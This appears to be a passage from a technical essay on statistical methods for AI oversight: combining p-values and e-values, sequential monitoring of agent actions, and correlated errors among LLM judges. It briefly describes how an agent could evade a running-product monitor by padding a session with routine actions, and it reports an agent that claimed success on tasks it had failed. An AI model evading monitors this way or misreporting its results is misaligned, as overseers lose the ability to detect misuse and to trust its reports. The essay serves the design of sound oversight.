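Tippett's method tests the same hypothesis using only the smallest p-value, here 0.06. In an ordinary session, each p-value has a 94 per cent chance of exceeding 0.06, so all three exceed it with probability 0.94³ = 0.83. The combined p-value is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, then adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number. Here that gives (1.41 + 1.55 + 1.28)/√3 = 2.45, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.007. According to the *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), the method first appeared in a 1949 study of soldiers, in a footnote about whether men with a better attitude were more likely to be promoted.

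| Method | Three weak signals: 0.08, 0.06, 0.10 | One strong signal: 0.001, 0.60, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Stouffer | 0.007 | 0.091 |
| Tippett | 0.17 | 0.003 |

Fisher's method can detect many weak signals because it multiplies all the p-values together. Ten p-values of 0.1 give 0.0008 with Fisher's method but 0.65 with Tippett's, because the smallest of ten p-values is usually below 0.1 by chance alone. Tippett's method works better when there is one strong signal, since it uses only the smallest p-value and corrects for the number of tests. Stouffer's method does worst in that case because any p-value above 0.5 has a negative z-score, which cancels part of the signal.

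*On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) likewise notes that Fisher's method is optimal in one theoretical sense but can miss a lot when only some of the tests carry a signal. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) shows that each common method is optimal in some setting. A designer should therefore choose a method based on how misuse would probably show up, and should do so before seeing the results, because running all three and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate.

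Fisher's method suits the detection of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in AI-generated text, because each passage may carry only a faint signal. *WaterSearch* (2025) uses the method to pool p-values from separate chunks of a document. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it to detect whether somebody has modified a language model, by combining tests on several features of the model's output.

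### Do all the conditions hold?

Fisher's combined p-value of 0.018 is evidence that at least one of the three parts of the session is abnormal, not that all three are. If a claim has three elements, the null hypothesis is that at least one of them is false. The intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger, tests this hypothesis using the largest p-value, here 0.10.

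*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a short proof that it is valid to accept an "all" claim when the largest p-value is 0.10 or less. If the claim is false, at least one element is false. The largest p-value can be 0.10 or less only if that element's p-value is too, which happens at most 10 per cent of the time. The other p-values don't affect this limit, so the test needs neither independence nor a correction for the number of elements.

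Requiring every test to succeed makes missed detections more likely. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains that a test for "all" needs an adjustment for missed effects but not for false alarms, while a test for "any" needs one for false alarms but not for missed effects. If each of three independent tests detects a true element 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. To guarantee that all three succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, however the tests depend on each other, each may miss a true element at most 6.7 per cent of the time.

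The intersection-union test resembles the legal rule that a plaintiff wins by proving each element separately, and it shares the rule's problem that an improbable claim can succeed. The test limits how often false claims pass, but if true claims are rare enough, most of the claims that pass will still be false.

The test for "all", which uses the largest p-value, also covers only the listed elements. Suppose A, B and C in the records example each have a p-value of 0.001. The combined p-value is then 0.001 in both versions, because none of the three tests checks whether the uploaded file is the exported one. That link needs its own test, with the null hypothesis that the files are different. In version 2, comparing the files gives a p-value near 1, so the combined p-value is also near 1 and the claim fails. Fisher's method would combine the same four p-values into about 0.000002. That result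 correctly rejects the hypothesis that all four premises are false, but a system that treated it as proof of the leak would accuse an innocent agent.

### At least two out of three

A designer may want to require more than one sign of trouble, but not every sign. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes a method, published by Benjamini and Heller in 2008, for testing whether at least k of n null hypotheses are false. It discards the k − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest, for example with Fisher's method.

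For "at least two of three", the method discards the smallest p-value, 0.06. The product of the other two, 0.08 and 0.10, is 0.008, and Fisher's formula for two tests gives 0.008 × (1 + 4.83) = 0.047. For "at least three", only 0.10 remains, which is also the result of the intersection-union test.

Discarding the smallest p-values prevents one strong signal from deciding the result. If only one of a session's three parts is abnormal, its p-value may be tiny, but discarding the smallest leaves two that are at least as large as those of the two ordinary parts. With p-values of 0.001, 0.60 and 0.70, the test for "at least two" discards 0.001 and gives a combined p-value of 0.78.

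Heller (2012) points out in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* that running these tests in order gives a lower bound on the number of false null hypotheses. In the example, the p-values for at least one, at least two and at least three abnormal parts are 0.018, 0.047 and 0.10. At the 5 per cent level, the designer can conclude that at least two parts of the session are abnormal, but the tests don't identify which ones.

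*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the same approach to test whether one algorithm beats another on at least a given number of datasets. In oversight, the approach suits cases where separate signs corroborate each other. It is a poor test for a list of required elements, because an agent that meets only three of the four conditions for a leak hasn't leaked anything.

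### Tests that share a cause

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods both assume independence. If three monitors read the same log and always return the same p-value, Fisher's method at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm whenever that p-value is below 0.123, so the false-alarm rate is about 12 per cent. With ten such monitors it is 21 per cent. Correcting for dependence is possible but difficult. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, found that common corrections still produced too many false positives at levels below 0.05, and proposed more accurate ones.

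The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and is valid however the tests depend on one another. It is only slightly more conservative than Tippett's method, giving 0.18 rather than 0.17 for the three monitors. Unlike Fisher's method, however, it can't combine several weak signals into stronger evidence. *TRACE* (2026), a watermark for records of agents' actions, uses Bonferroni to combine two tests, each at half the permitted false-alarm rate.

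Averaging p-values is not valid without a correction. Suppose the first p-value is below 0.1 in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions, and in those sessions the second is 0.1 minus the first. In the remaining sessions, the two are equal. Each p-value is valid by itself, but their average is 0.05 in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions, twice the permitted 5 per cent. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) explains that doubling the average corrects for the worst possible dependence. However, doubling often makes the test weaker than Bonferroni's. The doubled average is 0.16 for the three monitors, but 0.87 when one signal is strong and the p-values are 0.001, 0.60 and 0.70.

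The harmonic mean, which Hu and colleagues used to merge truth scores, is not a valid way to combine p-values, even independent ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* that the correction it needs grows without limit as the number of tests increases.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combined four dependent measures of how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Their method compares the sorted p-values with rising thresholds. For four tests at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the threshold for the smallest p-value is about 0.012 if the method must allow for any dependence among the tests.

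Li and colleagues tested four language models on two sets of questions. At a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the combined test detected 82 to 91 per cent of the prompts likely to cause hallucinations on TriviaQA and 57 to 71 per cent on CoQA. On TriviaQA it beat every individual measure for three of the four models, but on CoQA at least one measure matched or beat it for every model. Its advantage was consistency, since the measure that worked best for two models on CoQA was the worst for all four on TriviaQA. However, the researchers adjusted the thresholds to reach the 10 per cent rate, so the results don't show how well the version with the guarantee performs.

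### Multiplying and averaging e-values

*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) studies a measure of evidence that is easier to combine. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. An e-value of 20 or more can occur in at most 5 per cent of ordinary sessions, because otherwise those sessions alone would push the average above 1.

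A likelihood ratio is an e-value. Suppose a sign appears in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions, and the designer guesses that it appears in 80 per cent of misuse sessions. The ratio is 8 when the sign is present and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 when it is absent, so its average over ordinary sessions is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 1. If the designer guesses 50 per cent instead, the ratios are 5 and 0.56, and the average is still 1. A bad guess about misuse therefore reduces detections but doesn't increase false alarms.

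Independent e-values may be multiplied, because the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. This rule fails for dependent e-values. If three such signs always occur together, the product is 8³ = 512 in 10 per cent of ordinary sessions, and its mean across all ordinary sessions is about 51. But any e-values may be averaged, because the mean of an average is the average of the means, even when the numbers are dependent. When the three signs occur, the average of their e-values is 8, which is the correct likelihood ratio for three signs with one cause.

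Averaging e-values is justified because an e-value only has to meet a condition on its mean, which averaging preserves. Averaging support scores has no such justification. E-values also have no upper limit, so one of 90 and two of zero average 30, still enough for an alarm at 20. But averaging e-values protects only against false alarms. An e-value of 90 averaged with nine of 1 gives 9.9, which is too low to raise that alarm. An average of e-values or support scores also can't measure joint support, because it never exceeds the highest value.

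A designer can also convert p-values into e-values, for example with e = 1/(2√p). The p-values of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.10 become 1.77, 2.04 and 1.58, whose product is 5.7. This is well below the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5 per cent level, although Fisher's method would raise one on the same evidence. E-values have somewhat less power, but their rules are simpler and allow testing to stop at any time.

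That freedom matters when an AI system chooses its own tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, in which language-model agents test scientific hypotheses such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2". The agents design one experiment after another, convert each p-value into an e-value and multiply the e-values together. They stop when the product reaches 10, for a 10 per cent false-positive rate, or after the maximum number of tests. To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The table shows the range of results across three benchmarks.

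| Method | False positives | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 17–31% | 65–80% |
| Multiplied e-values | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| Multiplied e-values without a relevance check | 13–34% | 61–90% |

The relevance check serves a similar purpose to testing the linking relation. A language model judges whether each experiment is relevant to the main hypothesis. Without this check, irrelevant findings counted as support. The check is fallible, since it rated 85 per cent of a sample of experiments as strongly relevant, compared with 77 per cent for human reviewers. The guarantee also requires valid p-values. When the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 ran the system, false positives reached 78 per cent on one benchmark.

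### Watching a long run of actions

A monitor that checks 100 independent actions, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's correction requires fixing the number of checks in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows how long an agent will work.

Sequential e-values let a monitor check the evidence after every action, and stop at any time, while limiting false alarms. They need not be independent, provided that in an ordinary session each has an average of at most 1 given everything that came before. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by a new e-value after each action. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this running product ever reaches 1/α in an ordinary session is at most α, however long the session lasts. A monitor with a threshold of 20 therefore raises a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of ordinary sessions.

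Because each e-value can depend on earlier actions, this method can express joint support. In the Bayesian network for the records example, the export had a likelihood ratio of 8 and the upload after it had a ratio of 40. Their product is 320, so the alarm sounds at the upload, but it also sounds in version 2. The 5 per cent limit applies to all ordinary sessions together, so it allows a false alarm in every session that resembles version 2. A reviewer therefore still has to compare the files.

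Long stretches of routine work can also hide misuse. Suppose 1 in 21 ordinary actions looks suspicious, and the e-value is 3 for suspicious actions and 0.9 for the rest, so the average e-value for ordinary actions is 1. At the start of a session, three suspicious actions in a row bring the product to 27 and raise an alarm. After 100 routine actions, the product is 0.00003, and it takes 13 suspicious actions in a row to raise an alarm. An agent could exploit this in much the same way as it could exploit an average.

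*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a running likelihood ratio to detect agents that are about to fail. A verifier model scores each step, and the ratio compares how probable the scores so far are in failed runs and in successful ones. The method can only estimate this ratio, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. It therefore records the highest ratio in each of a set of successful runs and chooses a threshold that few of those runs exceed.

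The table shows their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 per cent.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

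*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to simple thresholds. On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, a calibrated threshold on the raw score was competitive with the method of Sadhuka and colleagues and raised alarms earlier. Both papers used problems from the MATH dataset, but they used different models and verifiers and measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues measured speed only on the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that misses slow failures can look faster. They also found that, with one model, the version relying on Ville's inequality exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate when that rate was set at 5 and 10 per cent, which is consistent with the warning about estimated ratios. A designer should probably try the simple threshold first and add the ratio only if it catches more failures on their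 own data.

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those. Their monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as unusual screen changes and phrases like "going in circles", and keeps the total from falling below zero. Routine actions therefore can't build up credit that offsets later signs of trouble, as they can with a running product, but the threshold has to be set by calibration instead of Ville's inequality. With a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the monitor caught 42 per cent of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6 per cent of successful runs. It caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently. Kumar and colleagues make no claim about agents that try to evade the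 monitor.

### Missing tests and the data required

A p-value doesn't distinguish missing evidence from evidence against a claim. A p-value of 0.7 for the upload could come from a complete log that shows no upload or from a damaged log that shows very little. If the log is lost, an intersection-union test should use a p-value of 1, so that the claim remains unproved. Fisher's method can leave the test out, but only if the loss is unrelated to what the log contained.

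E-values, like likelihood ratios, can distinguish an uninformative gap in the log, which gets a value of 1, from evidence against the claim, which gets less than 1. But evenly balanced evidence also gets 1, so the system still needs to record why a value is 1. This distinction is easily lost. In POPPER's published example, one of the four experiments produced no result, yet the final e-value of 30.78 is about half the product of the other three experiments' e-values, as if the missing result had been a p-value of 1.

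Significance tests need less data than likelihood ratios, because they can be calibrated without examples of misuse. But the number of ordinary sessions limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 sessions, the smallest possible value is 0.001. Bonferroni's correction for 100 checks at the 5 per cent level requires a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, which takes at least 1,999 sessions. The calibration method of Sadhuka and colleagues can give 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent with as few as 59 successful runs, but so small a sample requires a very cautious threshold.

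The ordinary sessions must also resemble the ones under review. When Kumar and colleagues applied their threshold to runs planned by a stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled. A designer therefore has to collect new ordinary sessions whenever the agent changes, and check that they are ordinary.

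## Several monitors judging the same premises

An oversight system can also ask several monitors the same question and combine their answers. Suppose five monitors each vote on whether the uploaded file matches the exported one. Unlike A, B and C, which are three separate facts that must all hold, the five votes concern one fact, so if the votes differ, at least one monitor is wrong.

Voting can correct the mistakes of individual monitors, but it can't supply information that none of them has, such as the hashes of the two files.

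### Majority voting

If each of five monitors is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse.

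Errors that occur together reduce the benefit. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent monitors would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two monitors' errors. With five monitors and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding monitors can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here.

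If each error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is how many independent monitors would give the same variance. The formula assumes that monitors have equal error rates and that the correlation is about the same for every pair.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority is right. If five monitors are each right 80 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, their majority can be right anywhere from 71.5 to 88.5 per cent of the time. It is right least often when errors often come in threes, because three wrong votes are just enough for a majority.

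### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with more options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but whatever the cause, a majority vote can be wrong when models share an error.

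More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy, because models that are usually right will usually agree.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor may therefore share blind spots with the agent it reviews, as well as with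 other monitors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to fact-checking. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

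Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the judges had been independent. Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three, because the weaker models made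 more mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates accuracy from correlation. If two monitors accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each have an error rate of 20 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is 13.6 per cent. Halving the correlation reduces that chance to 8.8 per cent, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 6.4 per cent.

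This helps explain why choosing models from different families did little good in tests of 15 models. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels. Each monitor judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the uploaded file is the exported one" and "the uploaded file is a different one". If two monitors accept both statements, they must share an error. The check can't detect monitors that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

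A majority vote can also waste knowledge that one of the voters has. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was impossible to tell from the votes alone which one to trust.

Letting models discuss a question before they answer may recover some of that knowledge. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google performed better after discussion than when their answers were just combined. One of its four tasks was detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger agent. The benefit depended on using models from different families, so diversity may matter more in discussion than in voting.

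### The doctrinal paradox

Voting creates a separate problem when a claim has several elements. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of three judges deciding a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
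| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the premises and wins if it votes on the conclusion. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2018) explains that voting on the conclusion respects the judges' final views, while voting on the premises gives the court a rationale.

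List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge at least two premises and the statement that both are true. No voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments, including everything that follows from them, while meeting three conditions:

1. The rule accepts any combination of votes, as long as each voter is consistent.
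2. All voters count equally, so exchanging two voters' judgments changes nothing.
3. The group's judgment on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The table shows why this is impossible for three judges. Under the second and third conditions, only the number of votes for a statement matters. Suppose two votes are enough for the group to accept a statement. The group then accepts the contract and the breach, so it must also accept liability, which has only one vote. One vote must therefore be enough for any statement, so the group also accepts "there was no contract" and contradicts itself.

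If two votes are not enough, the group doesn't accept that there was a contract, so it must accept "there was no contract" on one vote. But one vote is then also enough to accept liability, which implies that there was a contract.

Any way of avoiding the contradiction gives up one of the requirements. If the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, it breaks the third condition, because the votes on liability no longer count. If it follows one trusted monitor on everything, it breaks the second. If it votes only on liability, it avoids the contradiction because it takes no position on the premises.

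### Which vote finds the truth more often

The better voting method depends on whether both premises are true. Suppose three monitors judge the two premises, each judgment has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and all errors are independent. The table shows how often each method gives the right verdict on the claim that both premises are true.

| What is actually true | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
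|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 80% | 70% |
| Only one premise | 91% | 93% |
| Neither premise | 99% | 99.5% |

Voting on the premises does better when the claim is true because different monitors can make up the majority on each premise. A monitor voting on the conclusion is right in that case only if it judges both premises correctly, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Voting on the conclusion does slightly better when the claim is false, so if misuse is rare, it makes fewer mistakes overall but misses more of the real cases.

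Voting on the premises also reaches the right verdict for the right reasons more often. The vote is correct on both premises 80 per cent of the time, whichever premises are true. The chance that a majority of the monitors are each correct on both premises is only 70 per cent.

If the monitors are less accurate, adding more of them widens the gap between voting on the conclusion and voting on each premise. A monitor that is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time accepts a true claim with two premises only 49 per cent of the time, because it must judge both correctly. By Condorcet's result, adding such monitors makes a majority vote on the conclusion less likely to accept a true claim, while a majority vote on each premise becomes almost certain to be correct.

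All these figures apply only if the premises settle the claim, and A, B and C don't. In version 2 of the records example, monitors voting on those three premises would accuse the innocent agent, but a vote on the leak itself can give the right answer if most monitors notice that the files differ.

Iuliano's *Jury Voting Paradoxes* describes a similar danger with special verdicts, in which jurors answer separate questions and a judge derives the outcome. The jurors might reject that outcome. Iuliano recommends that jurors give an overall verdict and also answer written questions. An oversight system can likewise collect an overall judgment and answers about each premise, then send the case to a reviewer when the two conflict, since the conflict may reveal a missing premise.

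### Voting on outcomes instead of multiplying

In the conjunction problem, each element of a legal claim is probable but the whole claim is not. In *Conjunction and Aggregation* (2001), the law professor Saul Levmore argues that when a panel of judges votes on the outcome, the vote can partly replace multiplying the probabilities of the elements.

Suppose a claim requires two elements, six of nine judges accept each element, and a judge who accepts one is no more likely to accept the other. On average, four judges accept both (⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9), so the claim usually loses if the judges take a majority vote on the claim as a whole. It would succeed if they voted on each element separately, because each has a majority.

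Levmore makes a related argument about juries that must reach unanimity or a large majority. Suppose ten of twelve jurors must agree, and the tenth most convinced juror thinks each element is just over 50 per cent likely. The typical juror in that majority is more confident. If that juror thinks each of two independent elements is 75 per cent likely, the probability of both is still 56 per cent. Agreement between jurors may also justify more confidence than any of them reports.

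These substitutes work only if doubts about the case produce disagreement among the voters. Suppose a claim requires two independent elements, and nine monitors all think each element is 60 per cent likely. If each monitor accepts any element above 50 per cent, they will vote unanimously for the claim, even though their own estimates imply it is only 36 per cent likely. Monitors that share errors are especially likely to agree on an improbable claim in this way. It is safer to have each monitor estimate the probability of the whole claim before voting.

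### Learning reliability without labels

A majority gives every monitor equal weight, even if one is much better than the rest. The statistician Philip Dawid, who later wrote the statement for Sally Clark's appeal, and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each monitor's reliability without knowing the right answers. For yes-or-no votes on many claims, it works as follows:

1. Take the share of monitors that accepted a claim as a first estimate of the chance that it is true.
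2. Treating those estimates as correct, calculate how common true claims are, and how often each monitor accepts true claims and false ones.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the chance that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the method finds that one monitor accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, while two others each accept 60 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. If true and false claims are equally common and the first monitor rejects a claim that the other two accept, the odds that the claim is true are 1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. This gives it a 20 per cent chance of being true, although the majority accepted it.

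For five monitors, the method estimates 11 numbers, two for each monitor and one for how common true claims are. It can also include "can't tell" as a third answer, so a lost log doesn't count as a vote against the claim. But *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the method assumes monitors err independently once the true answer is fixed.

A simplified calculation shows how agreement reveals accuracy and why this assumption matters. Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and three monitors are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time on both. Call a monitor's edge twice its accuracy minus 1, so the edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If errors are independent, multiplying two monitors' edges gives twice their agreement rate minus 1. The first monitor agrees with the second 74 per cent of the time and with the third 66 per cent, while the second and third agree 62 per cent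 of the time. The first monitor's edge is therefore

√(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8,

which gives the correct accuracy of 90 per cent without any labels.

Now suppose the second and third monitors are copies of a model that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each agrees with the first monitor 66 per cent of the time, and they always agree with each other. Because the same calculation counts their shared errors as evidence of reliability, it rates the copies as 100 per cent accurate and the first monitor, which is actually the best, as only 66 per cent accurate.

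Real panels show milder versions of this problem. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for a simple majority. On the other three datasets, it beat the majority by at most 0.8 points. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, gained only 0.2 points on the main dataset.

Some researchers therefore try to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lets judges' votes depend on one another even when the true answer is fixed, because judges may share training data, architectures and prompts. Modeling dependence requires more numbers. Fully describing how five yes-or-no votes occur together takes 31 probabilities for true claims and another 31 for false ones.

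### Weaver and its successor

Weaver applies label-free weighting to verifiers that choose among a model's answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model write 100 answers to each question and 33 other models score them. Weaver discards the least useful verifiers and turns the remaining scores into yes-or-no votes. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often pairs of verifiers agree, and uses Bayes' rule to find the answer most likely to be right. It still needs labels for about 1 per cent of the questions, to estimate how often the Llama model is right.

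Across four sets of questions, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for choosing the most common answer. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9 per cent. Choosing the most common answer uses no verifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much Weaver's weighting of the verifiers contributed.

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison using data from the same experiment. The paper's method, also called FUSE, uses no labels. It measures how far the verifiers' votes depart from independence, then adjusts the score that counts as a "yes" from each verifier to reduce that departure.

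| Method | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH500 | MMLU | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 49.5% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Highest average verifier score | 57.6% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| Weaver | 64.1% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| FUSE | 64.4% | 92.8% | 94.1% | 91.4% |

Most of the improvement came from using verifiers at all. Weaver's weighting added 1.0 to 6.5 points over a plain average. Weaver's developers reported 72.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, eight points more than Lee and colleagues measured, so the size of Weaver's advantage on that benchmark is uncertain.

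Shared errors limited both Weaver and older methods. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra verifier helped less than the one before, and attributed this to shared biases on hard examples. Lee and colleagues found that an older method that assumes independent errors did worse than the plain average in seven of ten settings. On 649 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Weaver chose a right answer 51.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 52.1 per cent expected from picking at random. FUSE reached 54.3 per cent, only about 14 more right answers than expected from random choice.

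When every monitor makes the same mistake, no method can detect it from the votes alone, but planted cases can reveal it. Counting how often the whole panel fails on these cases is better than relying on correlations between pairs of monitors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on some mathematics, coding and science tests, pairwise correlations understated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

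A unanimous vote can be much weaker evidence than it appears if the monitors tend to make the same errors. Suppose five monitors judge whether two files match, and each is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not they do. In 60 per cent of cases all five repeat one monitor's answer, and in the rest they judge independently, so the correlation between any two monitors' errors is 0.6. If the system treats all their votes as independent, it will calculate a likelihood ratio of 4⁵ = 1,024 for five votes that the files match. But all five vote for a match in 61 per cent of cases where the files match and in 12 per cent of cases where they differ, so the true ratio is only about 5.
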